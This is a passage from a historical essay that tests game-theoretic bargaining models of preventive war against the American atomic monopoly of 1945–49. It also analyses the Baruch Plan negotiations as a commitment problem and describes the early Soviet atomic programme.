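Most of this evidence dates from 1947 to the spring of 1949, and the military position was changing quickly. In April 1950 LeMay told Air Force commanders that a year or so earlier his command could have dropped about twenty atomic bombs by the ninth day of a war, but that it could now drop seventy by the sixth. Bombing errors on a crew's first run at a target had been about 5,000 feet in early 1949 and had since halved. LeMay believed that if war came in 1950 or 1951, the United States would probably win it with acceptable losses. He thought that from about 1952 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to cripple his force or destroy the main American cities.

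LeMay was asking for money at the time, but he had reason to know, and he acknowledged that his bombers still had no long-range fighter escort and that several of the British runways were too short. The Harmon figures for aviation fuel also support him to some extent, since an air force that has lost nearly all its high-grade fuel supply cannot fly for long, and a modern army without air cover or petrol has trouble holding a continent.

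The forecasts for the ground war, though, were not improving. The Offtackle planners had more bombs than any planners before them, yet they were the ones who gave up hope of holding any part of France and put the return to Europe two years away. Between 1947 and 1950, the chance of wrecking Soviet industry in the first month improved, but Western Europe was still likely to be lost and it was still uncertain how the war would end.

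If LeMay was right, an official who favoured a preventive war in 1948 had a strong military reason to wait two years. By 1950 the bombers were closer to ready, but the Soviet Union had a few bombs of its own, and the United States had no better idea where to find them.

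## Did the bargaining models predict war in 1945–1949?

Applying Fearon's and Powell's conditions to 1945–49 requires estimates of the chance that the United States would win a war, how much a Soviet bomb would lower that chance, and how much of the stake the war would destroy. Any estimates would be guesses, but trying a range of values shows which estimate matters most.

### Numbers for the two conditions

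Suppose that each period is a year, δ is 0.9, and the stake is control of Western Europe. Winning means keeping control for good and never facing a Soviet bomb. An official who shared LeMay's confidence might have put the American chance of winning at 0.8, and one who had read the Harmon report might have put it at 0.6 or lower. The Soviet bomb might lower that chance by only 0.1 if a handful of Soviet bombs counted for little against hundreds of American ones, or by 0.3 if the danger to American cities made Washington likely to back down in a crisis.

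The war plans help somewhat in estimating the cost of war. The Offtackle planners expected to return to Western Europe two years after a war began. If reaching the Rhine took a third year, and Western Europe were worth nothing to either side until then, the three lost years would be worth 2.7 out of a total of 10, so the war would destroy about 27% of the stake. This estimate leaves out the dead and the ruined cities, which makes it too low, but it also overstates the loss by treating an occupied Europe as worthless for three years.

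The table gives the largest share of the stake that a war could destroy and still be worth starting for the United States. All the figures are illustrative and assume that both governments know it is the last year before the Soviet bomb, when the case for attacking is strongest.

| American chance of winning, before and after the Soviet bomb | United States sets the terms afterwards (Powell) | Savings from peace split evenly | Soviet Union sets the terms afterwards (Fearon) |
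|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.7 | 7% | 11% | 41% |
| 0.8, then 0.5 | 20% | 31% | 71% |
| 0.6, then 0.5 | 5% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.6, then 0.3 | 19% | 29% | 70% |

If war destroys 27% of the stake, the United States should never attack when it expects to set the terms later, and always attack when it expects the Soviet Union to set them. If the two sides evenly split what they save by avoiding war, it should attack only when the shift in power is large.

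The American chance of winning, which the armed services argued about bitterly, has little effect on the models' predictions. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 moves no threshold by more than eight points, because it makes both fighting now and bargaining later less attractive. The size of the shift in power matters a good deal more. But in most cases the prediction depends on how the two sides would divide the savings from avoiding war once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and no American document contains an estimate of that. In 1949 the Soviet economy was about a third the size of the American one, and Stalin had just lifted the Berlin blockade without stopping the creation of a West German state. He seems unlikely to have been able to dictate terms to the United States a year later, so even an equal split seems generous to him.

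At a cost of 27%, six of the twelve entries predict war. Weighting the entries equally, which is arbitrary but a starting point, gives a 50% chance of war. Suppose a rival theory puts the chance at 5%. A reader who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should, after four years of peace, give the bargaining model a probability of about one third. The case is therefore evidence against the model, but not strong evidence.

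Two other choices move the forecast a long way. Fearon's own formula treats the cost as a single loss that falls on the declining state. On that measure, war follows in all four rows unless it would cost the United States more than five-sixths of what it could expect to win. A shorter horizon has the opposite effect. In a two-period version of the model, Chadefaux finds that war follows if

p₂ > [(1 + δ)/δ]p₁ + [(1 − δ)/δ]c_B,

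where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning. With δ at 0.9, the first term on the right is 2.11 times p₁. Only one row passes, the one in which the Soviet chance rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A president who looked no further than the next two years would seldom start a preventive war, whatever the long-run arithmetic recommended.

### When the rival chooses to arm

Both conditions take the shift in power as given, although the Soviet bomb came from a decision to build one. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power result from such decisions. Kocher's short commentary on the article, *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of West Germany and Japan in the 1980s. Their economies were gaining on the American one, but Washington never treated them as security threats because neither government chose to build a powerful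 military or nuclear weapons.

In the basic model, a target state decides whether to pay a cost k to arm. If it arms, it will be able to get more by fighting in the next period. Call that gain, after discounting, G. The other state may see what is going on. If the target arms, the other state detects it with probability s, and it never gets a false alarm. It then either makes an offer or attacks, and an attack stops the new weapons from arriving. Call the total cost of that war to both sides C. The inequalities in Debs and Monteiro's appendix produce four outcomes:

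- If G is no more than k, the target does not bother to arm.
- If G is more than k but no more than C, the target arms and the other state lets it, because a war would cost more than it is worth.
- If G is more than both k and C, and (1 − s)G is no more than k, the target does not dare to arm. It would probably be caught, and the other state would attack.
- If G is more than both k and C, and (1 − s)G is more than k, the target sometimes gambles on escaping notice, and the other state sometimes attacks without any evidence.

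So war requires uncertainty about whether the rival is arming. With G = 0.3, k = 0.1, C = 0.2 and a 50% chance of detection, the target arms 80% of the time and war occurs 60% of the time. One in nine of those wars is against a state that was not arming. If the chance of detection rises above two-thirds, the threat of preventive war keeps the target from arming and there is no war.

Bas and Coe (2012) point out in *Arms Diffusion and War* that the United States knew for certain, long before the Soviet programme succeeded, that it existed, although American officials were unsure how far it had got. Ignorance in Washington therefore does not explain why the threat of war failed to deter Stalin. Since the programme was known, the model implies that either Stalin should have held back or the gain from a Soviet bomb was smaller than the cost of a war to prevent it. He went ahead, which in the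 model points to the second possibility.

This argument is better than the usual one from American inaction because it draws on a decision made in Moscow. If Stalin thought an American attack was likely, it was strange to start a crash programme. But he may have misjudged the danger or accepted it, and the model, in which both sides know all the costs, allows for neither.

How long a victory would last matters in this model too. In its longer version, a defeated target can try again after N periods, and the other state prefers to let it arm if

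G ≤ C(1 − δ)/(1 − δᴺ⁺¹).

Suppose that the bomb would shift 0.3 of the stake to the Soviet Union in every later year. If victory removed the danger forever, the United States would gain from a war as long as it lost less than 2.7 years' worth of the whole stake by fighting. If victory removed the danger for only four years, roughly the time the Soviet Union needed to build its first bomb, the limit would fall to about 1.1 years' worth. The three lost years in the Offtackle estimate come to 2.7, so the United States would only have broken even if victory had been permanent.

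Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but people also dispute whether the uncertainty in that case was the kind the theory requires. In a discussion beneath his commentary, Kocher cites the political scientist David Lake's objection that everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. If Lake is right, the invasion resulted from a mistaken belief that officials held with confidence. American officials in 1949 were also confident and wrong about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb.

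### War exhaustion and the Soviet window

The cost C may change over time. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, argues that the United States was too exhausted just after 1945 to credibly threaten a preventive war, but might be able to later. That prospect gave Moscow a reason to build a bomb quickly.

The argument starts from a puzzle about arms deals. Building a bomb is expensive, so both sides could gain if the rival paid the would-be builder not to build one. As an invented example, suppose the Soviet Union gets 0.3 of the stake each year without a bomb and 0.5 with one, building takes a year and costs 0.8, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The bomb would bring the Soviet Union a discounted total of 1.8 extra in later years, or 1.0 after subtracting the cost of building it. If the United States instead gave the Soviet Union a share between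 0.4 and 0.48 every year, both would do better than if the Soviet Union built the bomb.

If the United States could never attack, this deal would hold, because Washington would know that the Soviet Union could start building as soon as the concessions stopped. If the United States could attack from the beginning, the Soviet Union would not dare to build and would get its 0.3. The deal fails when war is impossible this year but possible next year. From next year the Soviet threat to build will not be credible, so the concessions will stop. The Soviet Union can count only on this year's concession. Even the entire stake for one year would add only 0.7, which is less than the 1.0 the bomb is worth, so it builds now.

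In the ordinary preventive war model, such as Fearon's, the rising state cannot promise to limit its demands once it is strong. Here the problem lies with the declining state, which cannot promise to keep making concessions once it has recovered.

American exhaustion is the best-documented part of the argument. The United States demobilised very quickly, and Britain's Chiefs of Staff had already given Churchill a discouraging answer on Operation Unthinkable. American strength did recover, and the number of bombers able to carry atomic weapons grew quickly in 1949. But much of the American rearmament was a response to the Soviet test and the Korean War, so it cannot be what drove the Soviet Union to build a bomb. The argument works only if Stalin expected American resolve to return whether or not he built one.

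There is less evidence on the Soviet side. Spaniel's summary refers to a Soviet decision to build nuclear weapons in 1949, but in August 1945 Stalin had already ordered the crash programme that Holloway describes. The 1945 date fits the idea of a window, since American exhaustion was about to set in, but it fits other explanations equally well. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) conclude that only very powerful states, and weak ones without firm guarantees from an ally, decide that the bomb is essential to their security. As one of the world's two strongest countries, the Soviet Union would probably have wanted a bomb however exhausted the Americans were.

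Spaniel's model also requires that Stalin would have given up the bomb in return for large enough concessions if he could have trusted the Americans to keep providing them. A Soviet document weighing such a trade would be strong evidence for the theory. The decree issued two weeks after Hiroshima, before anyone had offered anything, looks more like the work of a government that had already decided to build the bomb.

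Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* also applies the idea of changing credibility to domestic politics, not just war-weariness. A government that cannot credibly threaten war today may be replaced by one that can, so a state considering a bomb might want to finish it before its rival's next election.

### Waiting until the bomb is near

A war that is worth fighting on the eve of the Soviet bomb need not be worth fighting four years earlier. In Bas and Coe's model, one state has a new weapon and the other has a chance λ of acquiring it in each period. Write W for the American chance of winning while it has the monopoly, W′ for its chance afterwards, and c_US and c_SU for what a war would cost each side in every later period. Rearranged slightly, their condition for war is

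W − c_US + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(W − W′ − c_US − c_SU) > 1.

The bracket at the end means that there is no motive for war unless the shift in power is larger than the combined cost of war. If it is, the motive also depends on λ, the chance that the Soviet Union would get the bomb within the year. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the American chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If the combined cost of war was 10% of the stake, shared equally, war would be worth fighting once λ was above 14%. At a cost of 20%, λ would have to be above one in three. At 27%, no value of λ is high enough.

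Bas and Coe also let λ rise over time, as it does when a programme makes progress, and show that the case for attacking then grows stronger each year. A state can reasonably put off the war and its losses until the rival is close to a bomb, at the risk that the rival gets one sooner than expected. They think this may have happened in 1949. On the intelligence estimates of the time, λ was low until 1950, rose slowly in 1951 and 1952, and was substantial only from 1953. A government that trusted those estimates and expected to lose little in a war would have planned to fight in about 1952, and would have learned in September 1949 that it was too late.

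Uncertainty about the date of the Soviet bomb changes the table of twelve cases substantially. In the column where the Soviet Union would set the terms, war was worthwhile in every entry at a cost of 27%. With an uncertain date and the same cost, war is worthwhile only if the chance of a Soviet bomb within the year exceeds 21% in the most dangerous row and 86% in the least dangerous. No American estimate before August 1949 put the chance for the coming year near even 21%, so the forecasts alone are enough to change all four entries from war to peace.

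That result assumes that the Soviet Union gains time by conceding everything in dispute until it has the bomb, so the United States holds the whole stake while it waits. If the United States held only 0.6 of the stake, the 21% threshold in the most dangerous row would fall below 1%, and it should have either demanded much more or attacked at once. Truman did neither, though Stalin was tightening his hold on Eastern Europe. The forecasts can explain the peace only if American leaders already preferred what they held to what a war would bring them, and that preference depends again on the costs of war.

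The model does make good sense of Soviet secrecy. If the Americans could have watched every step, they would have seen the reactor at Chelyabinsk-40 start up and the plutonium accumulate, and at the last step λ would have been 1, its most dangerous value. If they could have seen nothing, λ would never have come close to 1, because a difficult project can go wrong at many points. In this model the rival hides its progress, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's the target hides the fact that it is arming. Moscow could not have reassured the Americans by announcing that the work was going badly, since it would have said the same if the work were going well.

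Bas and Coe also offer an answer to the political scientist George Quester, who asked why the United States was so unprepared if lack of preparation was all that kept it from going to war. Rearmament took only about two years once Truman's government decided on it, so they infer that a government expecting a Soviet bomb in 1953 had good reason to put off the expense in 1947.

There is evidence against their explanation. A government waiting for the right moment should have left some trace, such as a date by which its forces had to be ready or a plan for starting the war. The war plans instead begin with a Soviet attack. The forecasts also disagreed, and the shorter ones gave no reason to relax.

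The last difficulty concerns September 1949, when the United States detected the first Soviet test. Bas and Coe treat the shift as complete at that point because, they write, the Soviet Union had delayed the test until it had material for more bombs. But it had no material for a second bomb until November, so for several weeks the United States faced a rival that had shown it could build a bomb but did not have one. If Washington had been waiting only for the Soviet bomb to get near before attacking, it should have seriously debated an attack that autumn, even if the lack of trained crews and good target maps had quickly ended the debate.

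Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot settle the matter. American unreadiness and officials' willingness to voice moral doubts are consistent with a government that thought a war too costly, but also with one that thought it had time. Much of the evidence historians cite for the cost explanation is therefore weaker than it looks.

### Bargaining over the bomb itself

If Stalin feared a preventive war, he could also have tried to avoid it by limiting the power that worried the Americans. Chadefaux's theorem that states never fight if they can bargain over their future strength implies that the Soviet Union should have given up part of its atomic programme whenever the American threat was real. Chadefaux gives examples of rising states limiting their power. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul rebuilt the navy to only two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking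 an attack. In the Washington treaty of 1922 the United States, whose navy was about to overtake Britain's, agreed to scrap battleships it was still building.

An atomic programme is harder to limit than a fleet. Choiseul could stop at two-thirds of a fleet, but there is no such stopping point before a first bomb, which Chadefaux gives as an example of indivisible power. A treaty also could not take away what Soviet scientists knew. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, since knowledge produces military power only in combination with material things. For the Soviet project, those were ore, reactors and plutonium, which a government can hand over.

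Bas and Coe are more doubtful that concessions would work. If the rising state gives up some other source of strength, such as territory, it will still get the weapon, so the declining state will demand more concessions. If the weapon would greatly change the balance of power, these concessions would soon threaten the rising state's survival.

Unequal patience can also make such a bargain fail, and in Chadefaux's model the danger of war arises when the declining state is the more patient one. He suggests, with many reservations, that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, so the most dangerous pairing would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. In 1945–49 the democracy was losing its advantage, so by this reasoning the danger was low. But nobody can observe how patient a government is, and Truman's may have been patient, since it was then committing billions of dollars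 to Europe's long-term recovery.

In Chadefaux's model, a rising state that faces a credible threat makes concessions and the peace holds. In 1949 the peace held, but the Soviet Union had given up none of its nuclear programme. The simplest explanation is that Stalin did not think he had to make concessions, as his decision to arm also suggested.

### Can the models be wrong?

Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that the view of war as a failure of bargaining has displaced the older idea that states simply seek victory, and is now standard in textbooks. A theory that prominent should make predictions that can turn out wrong, and critics may doubt that this one does. In the table, no entry predicts war if fighting destroys 75% of the stake, and every entry does at 4%, so someone who knows the outcome can choose a level of destruction that fits it. Powell had a related worry about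 his own field. He wrote that if the inability to make promises leads to war in a different way in every case, then "commitment problem" is no more than a catch-all label.

An analyst can avoid this problem by taking the cost of war from papers written beforehand, which exist for the physical costs. The Harmon report, the Offtackle plan and the Munitions Board's review of mobilisation were all written before anyone could know whether the United States would attack. (Offtackle was approved in December 1949, but war was still possible then.) Where the Air Force and the Navy disagreed, the analyst can use their estimates as a range.

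Political and moral costs need the same treatment. Evidence for them would be polls, along with private diaries and minutes in which officials explain what they think voters or allies would not forgive. It has to show the costs officials expected from a war. A speech declaring that Americans do not start wars is not enough, because a president who was only waiting would have made the same speech.

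If high costs kept the peace, officials should have become bolder as the costs of war fell. This happened to some extent, since Trachtenberg found officials bolder by late 1952 than in 1950. There was still no preventive war, but by then the Soviet Union could have answered an attack with atomic weapons, which added a new cost even as others fell.

Evidence about costs would not be enough to defend the models, however, because at 27% the forecast depended on who would set the terms after the Soviet bomb, and evidence of what officials expected about that is missing. Bas and Coe report wide agreement among American policymakers that a Soviet bomb would remove a substantial advantage, worsen the weakness in Europe and expose the United States to surprise attack. That is evidence for a large shift in power, but it does not show whether the same people expected Stalin to make demands that they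 would have to accept.

Scholars can also limit their own discretion by fixing the coding rules before they look at a case. Monteiro and Debs published their rules for coding the threat a state faced, its relative power and the protection it had from allies, with a short justification for every country. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* goes further and proposes an indicator that researchers could check in advance, the declining state's strategy. It predicts that war is likely if that state has a strategy of manoeuvre, which aims at a quick decision, and that the shift will pass peacefully if it has a strategy of attrition. The article reports support for this in most of twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945.

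The American monopoly falls just outside that sample, which makes it a useful test. Offtackle was a plan for a war of attrition, so the rule predicts peace. Broiler, the 1947 plan, is harder to classify. If Njolstad is right that its planners hoped for an early surrender, it was meant to win quickly, but the United States did not yet have enough of the weapons it required.

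## The Baruch Plan as an attempt to solve the commitment problem

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the Soviet Union would give up its route to the bomb and the United States would then give up its own bombs. Fearon notes that a rising state can prevent a war by surrendering sources of its future strength, as the plan required of the Soviet Union. But because the United States, the declining state, would give up its weapons last, the Soviet Union would have had to rely on an American promise.

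Both governments had accepted the outline of such a deal before either saw the details. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy that would work in stages, completing each one before starting the next. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, the Soviet Union accepted the stages mainly in exchange for a close link between the commission and the Security Council, where it had a veto. The stages and the veto later became two of the main points of dispute.

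### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, whose members included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. In March 1946 the group produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They assumed that the American monopoly would end, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. A country reluctant to start wars might then be worse placed than its rivals, because it would be open to surprise attack.

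The consultants rejected the obvious treaty, in which every country promises not to build bombs and inspectors check. Uranium passes through much the same mines, refineries and reactors whether it is meant for power or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. A single gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors to check people as well as instruments, and few good scientists would want the job. Countries that suspected each other of cheating would also have a reason to start secret work themselves.

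The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the dangerous activities: uranium and thorium mining, large reactors, separation plants and all research on explosives. Countries could still run research reactors, as well as power stations on "denatured" fuel, which would be hard to turn into a bomb without another large plant. Baruch later told the United Nations that the public had overrated this precaution. The Authority's monopoly would make cheating easier to recognise, because any uranium mine run by someone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

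The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, and the consultants expected it to have a token guard at most. Their safeguard was to spread the plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others could take over their own and start on equal terms. Wu reports an estimate that a country that seized a plant would still need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. One of the planners imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff. In this scenario, the other members would then go to war with conventional weapons and attack the plant first.

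So the plan relied on warning time, which was useful only if somebody would fight in response. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a high chance of detection keeps a state from arming only if its rival would rather attack than let it arm. Once the Authority was in full operation, the United States would have had no bombs to attack with, and it was already demobilizing its army.

### Who would hold what

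The consultants' first draft had no full timetable, and Acheson's committee insisted on one. Bush pointed out that after demobilisation the bomb was the main source of American military power, so giving it up in a single step would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Groves wanted the stages spelled out, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants disliked the idea because a timetable would imply distrust. They gave way, but fixed only the first step, control of raw materials, and left the rest to negotiation.

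Acheson's covering letter suggested moving from raw materials to production plants and then to explosives, and the table follows that order. The entries on cheating are partly inferences from the powers the consultants gave the Authority.

| Stage | Who holds what | Who could cheat | How soon others would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating and ratifying the charter | The United States has all the bombs; other countries receive some basic theory | Nobody breaks a rule yet, but anyone can work in secret | Possibly not until a test |
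| Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | Every country gives up control of its ore and admits surveyors; the United States keeps its bombs and plants and may go on making bombs | The Soviet Union, by hiding a mine or a stock of ore | When surveyors find it, with no fixed limit |
| Authority takes over American plants and builds others abroad | The plants belong to the Authority, but most still stand in the United States, which may still have bombs | Any host country, by seizing a plant | At once, and about a year before the seizure yields a threatening number of bombs |
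| Full control | No country may own bombs; plants and stockpiles are spread evenly | Any host country, by seizing a plant; the United States, by hiding old bombs | A seizure at once; a hidden bomb perhaps never |

The Soviet Union would make its main concession in the second stage, and the United States would make its last one in the fourth. If the scheme collapsed in between, the plants would still be on American soil, which Barnard and colleagues openly counted as an advantage for their country. Washington would risk much less than Moscow. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the information needed for the opening talks might save a capable rival as much as a year.

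The consultants' danger signals, such as a mine, a reactor or a seized plant, all concerned production. They would not have revealed bombs that already existed, and only the United States had such bombs. Auditors could have compared the plants' past output with the bombs handed in, but they would have been working from American records.

### Baruch's changes

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom senators trusted, to lead the negotiation. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech presenting the proposal to the United Nations commission on 14 June, kept the Authority but gave it less control over mines. Mining executives and Baruch's own advisers had objected to international ownership, so the Authority would instead have "dominion" over raw materials, in a form that could vary by deposit.

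OSTI's *international control* treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the consultants' plan. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about it, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that possessed bomb material illegally, seized a plant or ran a dangerous project without a licence, and he wanted no country to be able to veto it. He told the commission that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debates.

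Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, which they thought unworkable. Baruch also asked the military chiefs. Eisenhower of the Army and Admiral Chester Nimitz of the Navy doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the Air Force supported them.

Removing the veto would probably have changed less than the quarrel over it suggests. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty and would not back down, only a war could stop it, and the other great powers could fight that war with or without a resolution. The American delegation pointed to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and suggested widening the meaning of "armed attack" to cover some preparations for an atomic one. The United States had insisted on a veto in 1945 because it would not let other countries order its forces into action. Giving up the veto on this subject would,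 however, have allowed a council in which Moscow had few friends to lawfully authorise a war against it.

Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once control was operating effectively and punishments for violations were in place. He gave no date and no test of whether control was effective.

### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed Baruch's order, putting disarmament before controls. His draft convention banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required every party to destroy its stocks within three months. Each government would pass laws to punish violators. Two committees would work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to ensure compliance.

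The Baruch Plan would have required the United States, which had nine bombs that summer, to give them up and make no more, and the Soviet Union to give up the right to make weapons it did not yet have. Either could have cheated, the Americans by keeping some bombs back and the Soviet Union by continuing its work in secret. There were no inspectors yet, so nobody could say how soon the other side would find out. According to Wu, the Soviet Union recognised that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control once the first was in force.

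In July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council would act against violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*). Soviet delegates later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but they refused to have inspectors stationed permanently in any country and offered almost nothing on undeclared plants, Washington's main worry.

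Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that the Soviet position did change that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that in October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that the delegation was only conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But Soviet statements stayed vague about what the inspectors could do.

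At the end of December the commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals, with ten members in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention amounted to a refusal. The Council sent the question back in March 1947, and in May 1948 the commission admitted it was at a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test.

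### Two promises that nobody could rely on

Each side had a sound objection to the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have gone back on its promise to disarm just when it had most to gain by doing so. Once the Soviet Union had handed over its ore and opened its territory, the Americans would have had the only bombs and nobody else could have made any, so the fear that had led Washington to offer disarmament would have been gone. Under Gromyko's plan, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to admit inspectors after the Americans had destroyed their bombs, and its army would still have been in the middle of Europe.

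In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. The commission's report made matters worse for Moscow by proposing that the commission itself decide when each stage was complete. American disarmament would therefore have depended on a body that had just backed the American plan by ten votes to none.

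An invented example shows how much trust the plan demanded. Take the figures used earlier to illustrate Spaniel's argument. The Soviet Union gets 0.3 of the stake each year without a bomb and 0.5 with one, building takes a year and costs 0.8, the discount factor is 0.9, and nobody attacks, so the bomb is worth 1.0 in total. Suppose that American disarmament would also raise the Soviet share to 0.5, because the Red Army would no longer face atomic weapons. The United States disarms after T years with probability q. If Baruch's sanctions stop the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb of its own, joining the plan is better for it than building when

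2q × 0.9ᵀ > 1.

If the Soviet government were certain that the United States would disarm, it could wait up to six years. If it put the chance at 60%, it could wait only one year, and at 50% or less it would refuse any timetable.

Now suppose that there are no sanctions, and that the Soviet Union can walk out and build a bomb if the United States fails to disarm on time. The condition becomes

(1 + q) × 0.9ᵀ > 1,

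and the government that puts the chance at 60% can wait four years. Baruch added the penalties to make the treaty safe for the United States, and in this example they make it much harder for Moscow to accept. A right to leave would have reassured Moscow, but Americans who expected the Soviet Union to use it would have had no reason to disarm.

### The dispute over American motives

People who think the offer was sincere can cite the intentions of the men who designed it. Oppenheimer hoped that cooperation on atomic energy would break down barriers between countries, and the consultants tried to keep any hint of Soviet bad faith out of their report. International managers would have run Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the United States made its bomb material, as well as any plant in the Soviet Union. The offer also made sense as self-interest, because a government that expects to lose its monopoly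 and fears a world with several atomic powers gains from a treaty that prevents one.

Other evidence suggests a wish to lock in the American lead. The consultants required that a country such as the United States still be relatively secure if the plan failed. Acheson's letter left open how long American bomb-making would continue. In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic weapons at Bikini Atoll. That October, Molotov told the United Nations that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. Wu finds that American officials concentrated on whether the system would work and gave little thought to whether Moscow could accept it. She also suggests that they thought they could insist on their own terms because they overestimated how long the monopoly would last.

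Caution explains most of this behavior as well as ambition does. A government that sincerely intended to disarm last would have acted the same way until the final stage, so Moscow could not have known which motive was at work.

On the most cynical reading, the Americans wanted the Soviets to refuse. Acheson had warned one of Baruch's advisers that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Wu also draws on Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on early arms control talks at the State Department and thought the Americans missed a chance in 1947. The Soviet Union proposed that year that the control body take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases", but nobody explored which cases those were. Bechhoefer also reports that by January 1947 demobilisation had gone so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". An official who knew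 this may well have been relieved when Moscow refused.

But Baruch seems to have chosen his terms because he wanted an airtight treaty. He had wanted to propose the abolition of all weapons until Secretary of State James Byrnes stopped him, and he thought the American people should know how little protection a mere warning gave them. If he had been hoping for a refusal, he would hardly have needed to add the clause on the veto, since the Soviet Union objected just as strongly to ownership and inspection.

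### Could any version have worked?

Those other objections make it unlikely that Moscow would have accepted the plan as the consultants wrote it. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in countries' internal affairs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that Stalin would not have accepted any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in the American lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

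Smaller steps might have required less of both sides. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs as soon as surveyors entered the Soviet Union and kept the few it had until later. Baruch offered to stop only once the whole system was working. Another suggestion, which Wu takes from Joseph Lieberman's book *The Scorpion and the Tarantula*, is that the United States might have recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence in return for Soviet acceptance of foreign inspectors. Wu thinks this cannot be proved or disproved. The trade would have given Stalin something he largely held already, and he would have had no reason to keep the inspectors once the Americans had granted recognition.

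The Soviet records give little sign that Stalin wanted any bargain. The Wilson Center account finds that he and Molotov followed the talks closely, but it does not infer that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and criticising the American plan while offering a reasoned alternative helped to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American weapons either. Gromyko had defended the Soviet position in the talks and was speaking after decades of an arms race, so his certainty owes something to hindsight. But Truman's letter about the gun, written during the talks, suggests that Stalin had judged him correctly.

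## What the Soviet Union did as the rising power

On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed that every country destroy its atomic weapons, the Soviet government ordered its bomb designers to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. According to the bargaining models, a state in the Soviet position should avoid war until it is stronger, hide or speed up the work that will make it stronger, and reassure the rival it is about to overtake. Stalin's government avoided war and both hid and sped up its work on the bomb, but it offered few reassurances, and those did not last.

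### The atomic programme

The decree of 20 August 1945 freed the atomic project from most of the normal rules of Soviet administration. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), Stalin's small wartime cabinet, gave Beria's Special Committee its own staff, budget and account at the State Bank. Two of the Special Committee's nine members, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists, and the rest were officials and industrial managers. A new agency, the First Main Directorate, ran the laboratories and factories. Its head, Boris Vannikov, gave up his post as commissar of munitions to take the job. No other institution could ask the Directorate for information without special permission.

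The decree also ordered the Committee to get uranium from abroad, naming Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and ordered Beria to organise espionage on atomic bombs and the uranium industry. He took charge of the work of every Soviet intelligence service in this field, so he controlled both the spies and the scientists who would use their reports.

Much of the labour for the Soviet atomic project came from prison camps. According to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, the security police decided in February 1945, before any atomic bomb existed, to send deported Crimean Tatars and skilled prisoners to mine uranium in Central Asia. There were 2,295 prisoners working there by August. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a Physics Today review of a book by the historian Kruglov, puts the industry's workforce in the late 1940s in the hundreds of thousands, including builders, many of whom were prisoners.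 German scientists and engineers worked mainly on uranium enrichment.

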